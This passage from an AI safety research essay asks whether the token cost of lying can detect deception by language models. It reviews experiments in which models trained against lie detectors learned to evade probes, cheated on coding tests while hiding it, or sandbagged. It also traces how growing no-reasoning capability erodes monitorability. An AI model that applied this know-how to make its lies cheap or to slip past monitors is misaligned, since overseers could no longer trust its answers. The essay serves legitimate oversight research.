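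How a developer penalises computation also matters. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) distinguishes limiting the most computation a model can use from penalising the average amount it uses. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens, a model that needs 400 for its task can use the other 600 for scheming without penalty. A per-token penalty would apply to those 600 as well. The essay suggests starting with a low limit and raising it slowly until the model performs well, in the hope that the first model to succeed is honest. It predicts that AI companies will want such methods anyway because they save money.

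A penalty on reasoning tokens is of the second kind, and Hubinger thought written reasoning could create this sort of pressure. He expected it to make deception depend on how hard the question is. Deceptive reasoning would be unnecessary extra computation on easy questions, but hard questions require complex reasoning anyway, and deception might be the easiest way to reach a good answer.

### What each side has to assume

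Much of the disagreement depends on g, the reward for lying. The essays in favour of speed penalties compare models that perform equally well in training, and *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* even defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that improves performance. This makes g zero, so any extra computation needed for lying is enough to favour honesty, in principle even the fast deceptive program's single check. Premise 3 concerns training that rewards lying, for instance because a human rater prefers a pleasing falsehood. The penalty then has to outweigh the reward to favour honesty.

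Better scoring encourages honesty by reducing g, the extra reward from lying, but it makes the remaining lies even harder to detect from a token count. If g falls from 1 to 0.1 while λ, the penalty per token, stays at 0.01, lying increases the model's total reward only when it takes fewer than 10 extra tokens, rather than 100.

Defenders also need lies to require more than g/λ of computation, no matter how much the model is trained. As with the employee's cover story, this is unlikely for rehearsed lies but more plausible for newly invented ones. A model under this penalty might therefore learn to answer unfamiliar questions honestly but keep lying on familiar ones.

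Critics have to assume that training will find lies that take little computation. Even if such a lie would score well, it makes no difference if the model stops lying before trying it, or if a KL penalty outweighs the gain from switching to it. The arguments about minimal circuits don't settle this, because they compare finished programs and ignore how training reaches them. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that many of the arguments lack formal proofs and that it is unclear how well they apply to neural networks.

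They carry over poorly to a single forward pass, where a standard model does the same amount of arithmetic whether it lies or tells the truth. The number of tokens a model writes does vary, so a penalty on written tokens can have an effect, but it would not have discouraged Llama's one-word lies, which needed no written reasoning. Such a penalty is most likely to discourage lies that a model can work out only by writing.

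## What happens to a detection signal when models are trained

No published experiment appears to have trained a model directly against a signal based on the cost of lying. To test premise 3 this way, researchers would reward a model for successful lies, penalise every reasoning token, and then measure how often it lied and whether its lies still took longer than its truthful answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained models against probes, and from others that trained models to reason more briefly but did not study lying.

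### Rewarding the lies a detector misses

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes a hypothetical company with two kinds of human rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. Expensive raters notice lies and reject them. To save money, the company trains a lie detector on a small set of answers that the expensive raters have checked, then sends those raters only the answers that the detector flags. Lies that the detector misses go to cheap raters, who prefer them to the truth.

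To simulate this, the researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations. Each one gives an AI assistant background facts and a question, and includes one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts, so the model always has the information it needs to answer truthfully.

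The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the data. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. Simulated raters chose between answers according to these scores, and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the raters' choices, using either DPO (direct preference optimisation) or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers in the data. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained to imitate the raters scores them. Training then reinforces the answers that score best.

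The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all the runs, GRPO produced models that deceived more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates, but the original model already deceived on 22% of questions, so DPO mostly kept the model from becoming more deceptive. The original model often deceived on questions where, according to the background facts, someone had forced the assistant to lie.

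The scores alone do not explain why the 57% detector failed. If a detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie scores

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever t is above one third. At 57%, the average lie scored only 0.29. A model that could not tell which lies would escape would have done better by telling the truth. The GRPO model must have learned to favour the lies that escaped, much as the toy model predicts for lies that take little computation. Cundy and Gleave think DPO did not learn this because it saw only one pair of answers to each question and never got feedback on attempts of its own.

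A KL penalty prevented evasion in some conditions. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised β, the weight of the penalty. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less, because the data contained so few undetected lies that the reward model had trouble learning what they had in common. A more capable reward model learned this more easily, and GRPO then needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. The safe detection rate therefore depends on the rest of the training process. Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%. They doubt that KL penalties as strong as theirs are practical for the largest models, whose developers use ever lower values of β.

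The deceptive models' lies still looked different from truthful answers. Many of the lies from the model in the table's second row scored well above truthful answers on the detector, but just below the cut-off used in training. A lower cut-off would have caught them, with more false alarms.

### Training against a probe on the model's own activations

Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the activations of the original model, even when it scored answers written by the trained one. Their experiment therefore could not show what happens when training changes the internal states that a detector reads.

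In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models against a deception probe in a coding environment where a model could earn reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. They distinguish three outcomes: the model may become or remain honest, it may keep deceiving while its activations no longer trigger the probe, or it may keep deceiving with outputs that don't trigger the probe. Training produced honest models when the penalty for triggering the probe and the KL penalty were both high enough.

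The second outcome, in which activations drift away from what the probe learned to recognise, occurred during ordinary reinforcement learning whether or not the researchers penalised the model for triggering the probe. The penalty encouraged changes only in what the model wrote. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this is expected with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, because they adjust a model by making some outputs more likely and others less likely.

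*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct method. The researchers calculated how each weight affected the probe's score and adjusted the weights to lower it, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. They compared frozen probes with probes that they kept updating as the model changed. In runs meant to make models less harmful, the models soon satisfied the frozen probes completely but still complied with harmful requests. Training against the updated probes made the models much less harmful.

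In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05. For each model, the researchers picked the version with the highest MASK score among those that had kept their general abilities, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was.

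New probes trained on the finished models still separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Those figures are for instructed lies like the ones used to train the probes, so a probe might not catch the lies the model still told under pressure on MASK.

This result is the best evidence against the claim that training against a detector always ruins it. But the training didn't reward lying, whereas in DolusChat an undetected lie scored twice as much as the truth. The experiment therefore tested an easier case than the one premise 3 describes.

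Training against one signal can also leave another intact. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026), researchers rewarded models for completing coding tasks and for satisfying a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models kept cheating on the tasks while writing reasoning that looked harmless. Linear probes, which were not part of the reward, still detected a large share of the cheating from the activations behind that reasoning. However, the study examined cheating rather than lying.

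However, probes may work partly by picking up clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested them on models trained to misbehave without mentioning it. For sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 when the text revealed the behaviour. For biased answers, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. A model that had learned to lie without writing about it might be hard to catch with either a probe or a token count.

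### Signals that drift when nobody penalises them

A detector can fail because of optimization pressure on its signal, as Premise 3 describes, but also because training for an unrelated purpose changes the model it monitors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to recognise harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. None of these probes is a lie detector. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on them, for a total of 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

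Updates that only stored the weights less precisely, to save memory, did little damage, with at most 3.3% of the probes losing 0.05 or more of AUROC. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of data, did far more damage. Between 43% and 54% of the probes lost that much, depending on the method, and about one in seven ended up with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

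Most of the lost information was still in the models. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of what the old ones had lost. He could also repair the old probes without new labels, by comparing how the original and updated models represented the same texts and converting the new activations back into the old form. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps and a similar conversion restored them.

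Drift does not always harm a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines a direction in the activations that probes use to recognise unsafe prompts. In models trained to imitate a stronger model, this direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the original probes' performance changed by at most about 0.01.

A detector can also become unusable because its cut-off no longer fits, even if it ranks answers as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cut-offs so that their probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with updated versions. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. False alarms at least doubled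 in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, which involved different kinds of update and a different prompt format, they doubled in two and halved in one.

The same thing could happen to a token count. Suppose that truthful answers have a mean length of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. A cut-off of 633 tokens flags 1% of them. If a new version of the model writes 130 more tokens for every answer, including lies, the same cut-off flags about 15% of truthful answers. The gap between lies and truthful answers and the AUROC both stay the same.

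This sort of failure is easy to repair. Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new cut-off. For a detector based on token counts, the equivalent would be a set of questions the model has no reason to lie about.

### Training for shorter reasoning

Optimization pressure on a token count is most likely to come from developers trying to save money. Written reasoning is slow and expensive, so they train models to use less of it.

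A simple penalty on tokens can make a model worse at its task by removing useful work along with any waste. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.2-1B, trained on school maths with 1 point for a correct answer and a deduction of 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its average answer on the GSM8K problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because the shorter answers saved more points than the lower accuracy lost.

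With that penalty, a lie that takes 100 extra tokens has to score half a point higher than the truth to be worth telling. The penalty might discourage long lies, but it might also cause more errors by stopping the model from reasoning long enough to find the truth.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three gentler methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) ThinkPrune cuts answers off at a fixed length during training, so an unfinished answer earns no reward. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it. GLP, a group length penalty, has the model answer the same problem several times and rewards correct answers for being shorter than the others.

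The researchers tested whether the shortened reasoning still revealed influences on the model's answer. They did not study lying. In one test, the prompt contained information about the user's opinions, and another model had to judge from the reasoning whether these had swayed the answer. Although the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. The trained models were also no more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

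Another test added a misleading remark to the prompt for a medical question, such as that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models scored slightly lower than before, usually by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its shortest target, 512 tokens, where the score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models (from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B). The amount by which training shortened the reasoning predicted the drop in score better than the final length did. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of length penalties. One found no consistent effect on monitoring, and the other found a harmful effect in toy tasks.

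Shorter reasoning usually gave less information about how the model would answer similar questions. The drop was significant in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. This matters for lie detection in general, because benchmarks such as MASK rely on consistent answers to identify a model's beliefs. More varied answers make it harder to establish that a particular statement was a lie.

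These results concern what a reader can learn from the reasoning, while a token count measures only its length, so one could change without the other. A model might write reasoning half as long as before and still mention every influence on its answer, but no longer write more when it lies. Nobody has measured this, but the three methods should affect the count differently.

If training shortened every answer by the same proportion, the token count would rank lies and truths as before. Truthful answers of 400 tokens and lies of 500 might become 120 and 150, and the operator would only have to lower the cut-off. A fixed limit such as ThinkPrune's is more of a threat because it affects only long answers. With a limit of 450 tokens, a typical truthful answer would fit and a typical lie would not, so the model would have to shorten its lies or tell fewer of them.

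L1 could make token count useless for detecting lies without affecting how hard it is to lie. A model that follows length targets exactly will write 1,000 tokens when told to, whether or not it is lying, so the count would depend more on the instruction than on the work the answer needed.

GLP might put the most direct pressure on the cost gap, because it compares answers to the same question, which a deployed detector cannot do. If the scoring rule marked some lies as correct, GLP would reward short lies over long ones, and would reward truthful answers most where they were shortest. Training could then produce either honesty or short lies, depending on which it found first.

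All three methods trained on competition maths problems, but they also shortened reasoning on a general knowledge test. A developer could therefore weaken a token-count detector without including any lies in the training data.

### How far the results apply to cost signals

No cost signal measured so far has reached the accuracy that Cundy and Gleave recommend. Their detector caught about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers. The table shows how well token counts might detect lies on the multiple-choice questions that Morales and colleagues used, again assuming that the logarithms of the counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

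| Model | Lies caught if 1% of truthful answers are flagged | Truthful answers flagged if 90% of lies are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen | 48% | 16% |

Based on the DolusChat scores, lying would be rewarded more than honesty on average unless the detector caught more than a third of lies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the Gemma and GPT-OSS detectors would not catch that many. The Qwen detector would, but a detector that caught 57% of lies did not keep a GRPO model honest. These figures are only a rough guide because they depend on an assumed spread and on easy, instructed lies.

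Accepting more false alarms to catch more lies could itself lead to more deception. In a preliminary experiment, Cundy and Gleave penalised every flagged answer automatically instead of having someone check it. Deception fell as the detector caught more lies, but seemed to rise again when it caught more than 90% of them, where false alarms were common. They suggest that penalising truthful answers helped the reward model learn how the detector worked, although one unusual run may account for much of the increase. Similarly, a penalty on reasoning tokens applies to long truthful answers as well as long lies.

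Training can also act on a token count more easily than on a probe's output. In DolusChat, the reward model had to learn from examples which lies would escape detection, and an accurate detector left few such examples. A length penalty requires no such learning, because the length of every answer is known exactly. If the argument in *The Obfuscation Atlas* is right, reinforcement learning mainly acts on what a model writes, which includes the number of tokens but not the activations.

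An operator cannot retrain a token-count detector the way researchers retrain probes. Activations contain thousands of numbers for every token. When training changes them so that one probe stops working, the difference between lies and truths often survives in another combination of those numbers, which a new probe can find. A token count is a single number. If lies and truthful answers come to have the same distribution of lengths, no new cut-off or conversion will separate them, and the operator would have to measure something else.

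Drift is less of a problem for a detector that uses only one number, the count of tokens the model writes. A probe can fail after an update because the same information now lies in a different direction, but tokens can still be counted the same way. An update can change how many tokens the model writes or how much that number varies, and an operator can check both with a few hundred truthful answers.

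Cost signals have another advantage over probes. Models in the frozen-probe experiments evaded the probe while keeping almost all of their general ability. But models often need their reasoning tokens to perform well, as the fall in Llama's maths accuracy shows, so a model that has to work out its lies in writing might respond to pressure on the token count by telling fewer lies or less convincing ones.

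Researchers could test this directly by training a reasoning model on DolusChat with a penalty on tokens in place of the probe, while rewarding the lies that cheap raters prefer. They would need to compare the trained model with a copy from before training, on both familiar and new questions, to tell whether it had learned to lie with less reasoning, to pad its truthful answers or to stop lying.

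## Whether growing capability closes the cost gap

Premise 4 is a threat to cost-based detectors even if no developer puts pressure on the signal, because lying may also become easier for models as their general reasoning improves.

The premise that growing capability closes the cost gap combines three claims. A stronger model might need fewer steps for any given lie. More lies might become easy enough to tell without written reasoning. The model might also lie more skilfully, with stories that hold up better under questioning. More skilful lying could raise or lower the cost of a lie, because a better story may take more work to construct. Greater skill mainly affects detectors that examine what a model says. The first two changes would both shrink the cost gap but affect a detector very differently.

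### Fewer steps for the same lie

The model in the earlier example averages 400 reasoning tokens on truthful answers and 500 on lies, with a standard deviation of 100. If a stronger model needs half as many tokens for every step, the gap shrinks to 50 tokens, but the standard deviation also shrinks to 50. The operator only has to lower the cut-off, as when training shortens every answer by the same proportion.

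| Effect of greater capability | Truthful answer | Lie | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Everything halves | 200 | 250 | 50 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Only the gap halves | 400 | 450 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| The gap halves and the noise falls by three quarters | 200 | 250 | 25 | 2 | 0.92 |

The gap would halve on its own if the stronger model improved only at tasks specific to lying, such as choosing a believable falsehood. Detection would improve if the stronger model's reasoning became much more regular, for instance by reaching fewer dead ends.

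Evidence that stronger models lie in fewer tokens would therefore not be enough to support premise 4. Researchers would also need to know how long the same models' truthful answers were and how much their length varied. The three models that Morales and colleagues tested show no clear pattern between size and the gap. GPT-OSS-120B is much larger than the other two, but its gap fell between theirs. The models also come from different developers, so differences in training could hide any effect of capability.

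### Lies that need no written reasoning

Proportional shrinkage is harmless until the model writes nothing, because a token count of zero looks the same for a lie and a truthful answer. Some lies, such as Llama's one-word lies, are already this easy, and Gemma's lies on descriptive questions may have come close.

A model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can leave unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written reasoning. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so when each step depends on the last, a model can do only so many before it has to write down an intermediate result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma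 3 models, and also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than models that use all of them.

These bounds limit how many steps a model could perform internally, but a model may have learned to use only a fraction of them. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ greatly in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Developers can also change the limit. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that some architectural changes could greatly reduce how much monitors learn from written reasoning.

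Researchers measure models' practical capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this on competition maths problems that models had to answer without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports horizons of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI cautions that the Astra figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

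*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes a separate estimate based on 37 tests of many kinds. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests could not show the limit of its abilities. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, though its range ran from under a minute to about an hour.

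A commenter objected that the upper end of the range assumes Astra fails on all tasks longer than two hours, when it might well succeed on some. The commenter would say only that Astra's horizon, if it has a well-defined one, is probably above 8 minutes. Both measurements suggest a large rise, but one jump between models is not enough to show how fast the limit will keep rising.

A liar also usually needs better than even odds of getting the story right. The same analysis put Astra's horizon at 19 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only about a minute and a half for an 80% success rate.

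Astra's improvement was uneven. The table gives the percentage of answers each model got right without written reasoning on some of the short-answer tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne problems | 59 | 99 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Strategic scheming, with a numerical answer | 68 | 92 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
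| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

Sally-Anne problems test whether a model can work out what someone with a false belief will think or do, which a liar also has to keep track of. Astra's near-perfect score suggests that this part of lying may no longer need written reasoning. Astra still did badly on sudoku and crosswords, where many entries have to fit together, as the details of an elaborate cover story do. The comparison is loose because the models did not have to lie in these tests.

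Questions that require linking several facts gave similarly mixed results. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* includes a table of selected examples. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra did well on some and badly on others.

A model may also be able to use the prompt as extra space for computation. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the user's message raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, while its reasoning-token count stayed at zero. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but the model can do more internal work while it processes them. Adding numbers did not help on every test, and shorter runs made Astra worse at the scheming problems.

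To see how a longer horizon affects a detector, suppose that six questions would take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes to answer truthfully, and twice as long to answer with a lie. Suppose also that a model writes nothing for tasks shorter than its horizon, and that for longer tasks it writes an amount proportional to the task's length.

| Model's horizon without writing | Truthful answers with no reasoning tokens | Lies with no reasoning tokens | AUROC of the token count |
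|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.65 |
| 3.6 minutes | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.64 |
| 30.9 minutes | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.60 |
| More than 64 minutes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 |

Raising the horizon from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes lowers the AUROC only slightly here, because the hardest lies still need writing. But on the three easiest questions alone, the same change would lower it from 0.72 to 0.50. Real horizons are not sharp limits, so the decline would be more gradual. Still, growing capability should defeat the detector on easy lies long before it does on hard ones.

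### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can work out what a model did from the record it leaves. The paper introduced tests in which a second model reads the first one's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question about its behaviour. It also examined how the results changed with more training and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning generally makes the second model more accurate.

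OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, most of the difference between the models disappeared, but it remained in two of the tests. In one of these, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

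According to OpenAI, Astra seems less likely to write out its reasoning and less reliant on doing so. Premise 4 predicts this kind of change. However, the tests measured what a monitor could infer from the reasoning and did not compare the lengths of lies and truthful answers. Shorter reasoning could leave d′ unchanged, as in the table's second row, unless it became so short that the count was often zero.

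Astra is also better at controlling how it reasons. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their written reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control might also be able to keep its lies and truthful answers to the same length, although these tests did not measure that.

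The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study from months earlier, by OpenAI and three universities, in which most models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time. Larger open-weight models had more control than smaller ones, but reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. In Astra, by contrast, control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that it rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

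OpenAI is fairly confident that it did little or no direct training of Astra on how its reasoning looked. This suggests that greater capability was responsible for the decline in transparency, which favours premise 4 over premise 3. But according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI later studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed declining transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to capability. Any part of the decline that comes from saving computing power belongs under premise 3.

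The same report describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a more powerful model with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. A developer willing to use the extra computing power can therefore sometimes get the same performance with more visible reasoning. This weakens the claim that greater capability must make the token count useless.

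OpenAI said that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But Astra's reasoning also revealed less in tests without that instruction. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. So if a lie still needs written reasoning, Astra would probably have to write that reasoning in a recognisable form, and a detector could count the tokens.

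Worried outside researchers started a public debate. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

### Lie detectors that improve with capability

The strongest evidence against the idea that capable models are simply harder to catch comes from *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of AISI (2026). The researchers tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. The lying prompts included direct instruction, pressure and role-play.

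They compared four detectors:

- A separate language model read the transcript, including the written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied.
- A probe read the model's activations while it gave its answer.
- Another probe read the activations at the model's yes/no reply when asked whether it had just lied.
- A classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, following the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues.

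All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlations between detector accuracy and a standard index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and all were statistically significant. Cooney and colleagues see this as some evidence that a model's internal representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as capability grows.

The judge uses content, the probes use activations, and the classifier uses answer probabilities, so none of these detectors measures cost. A stronger model could represent the difference between truth and falsehood more clearly, which would help a probe, and still need fewer tokens to lie. The positive trend therefore does not show that the cost gap grows or even persists. The judge may also have done better because nobody told the models to hide their lying in their written reasoning.

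Accuracy fell when Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two related 27-billion-parameter models to lie. The versions learned hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing maths questions, and denied them when asked. The researchers checked that each model's written reasoning showed it knew about the behaviour. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

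| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the models were selected for reasoning that revealed the truth. Two of the detectors also did poorly when a prompt produced one of the same hidden behaviours, so training did not cause the whole drop. Cooney and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their experiment could not show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as capability grows.

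Their trivia questions could be used to test premise 4 directly. For each reasoning model among the 31, researchers could compare how many tokens it used for lies and for truthful answers, and calculate d′. They would also need a set of harder lies, because simple trivia may soon need no written reasoning.

### Whether stronger overseers keep lying difficult

How hard a lie is to tell depends on who will check it. Each step of lying may be easier for stronger models, but stronger overseers could check more of the story, which would add steps. Suppose a liar uses 10 extra tokens to make its story fit each fact the overseer might check. With 10 such facts, the lie takes 100 extra tokens. If a stronger model needs only 5 tokens per fact, the overseer would need to be able to check 20 facts to keep the gap at 100.

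The overseer may not need to keep the gap that large, because if the noise in the stronger model's token counts has also halved, checking the original 10 facts keeps d′ the same. The more serious problem is that the model may be able to make its story consistent without writing out any reasoning. If AISI's maths results applied to lying, a lie would have to be between eight and nine times as demanding to make Astra reason in writing as to make GPT-5.6 Sol do so.

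Human overseers are unlikely to improve that quickly. Christiano and colleagues assumed this when they compared an increasingly capable predictor with a human of fixed ability. AI overseers could improve alongside the models they check. They would do best to ask questions that make a liar work through many steps, each depending on earlier ones, because a model can check many separate facts in parallel within one forward pass.

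For example, an agent might falsely claim to have run a 30-step data-cleaning script. The overseer could ask how many rows were left at the end. An honest agent would copy the number from its log. To get the right number, a lying agent would have to work through all 30 steps, each of which depends on the one before. Asking for only the final number also stops the liar from doing this work in the text of its answer.

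But the liar could make up a number, which takes almost no work. It has a reason to do the calculation only if the overseer might run the script, and an overseer that runs the script will catch a wrong number without measuring how much work the answer took. A cost signal is most useful when the overseer can check only some answers and the model cannot tell which. The possibility of a check means that a careful lie takes more work, and the token count can help the overseer decide which answers to check.

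A more capable overseer will not necessarily make good use of what it sees. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many records the comparison used. AISI suggested that models from the same family may share blind spots.

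This test involved violations in general, so we cannot use it to judge how hard lying had become. It does suggest that plausible reasoning can mislead an overseer, even one newer than the model it is checking. A token count avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, but it can help only with lies that still take extra writing.

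## What a weakened cost signal can still do for oversight

Under Premise 5, a detector is useless if there is no gap, but training and growing capability may shrink the gap without eliminating it. How useful a small gap is depends on how rare lies are and what an overseer does with a flagged answer.

### Finding rare lies

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 1% of them are lies, and the overseer sets the cut-off so that the detector flags 5% of truthful answers. The detector will flag 495 of the 9,900 truthful answers however large the gap is. The gap affects only how many of the 100 lies the detector flags.

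| d′ | Lies flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are lies | Checks needed per lie found | Share of unflagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 521 | 5% | 20 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 508 | 2.5% | 40 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 500 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

With a d′ of 1, an overseer who has time to check about 500 answers by another method, such as rerunning a calculation, would find five times as many lies by checking flagged answers as by picking at random. With a d′ of 0.5, they would find two and a half times as many. A flag is not proof of lying, since even with a d′ of 1, 19 out of 20 flagged answers would not be lies.

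The same detector cannot certify an answer as honest, because passing the test reduces the chance that the answer is a lie only from 1% to 0.8% (last column).

If the overseer checks only flagged answers, lies that take little extra effort to tell will mostly escape. It would be sensible to use some of the checks on answers chosen at random. Random checks also help show whether the detector still works, because if it does, lies should be more common among flagged answers than among random ones. That evidence builds up slowly, since 100 random checks would find one lie on average.

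A weak signal can also help testers compare versions of a model, because averages over many answers are much less noisy than single answers. Suppose testers ask each version the same questions with and without a reason to lie. If a version lies in 10% of its answers when it has a reason to, and each lie takes 100 extra tokens, its average token count rises by 10 in that condition. With 2,000 answers per version in each condition and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the difference between two versions' increases has a standard error of about 4.5 tokens. Testers would probably notice if the rate of lying rose from 10% to 30%, which adds 20 tokens, but not if it rose to 12%, which adds 2.

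Overseers comparing the average extra reasoning in two versions of a model could not be sure what had changed. The average would stay the same if the new version lied twice as often with half as much extra reasoning per lie, and temptation might lengthen a model's reasoning even when it ends up telling the truth. A difference in the average is still a reason to investigate the new version.

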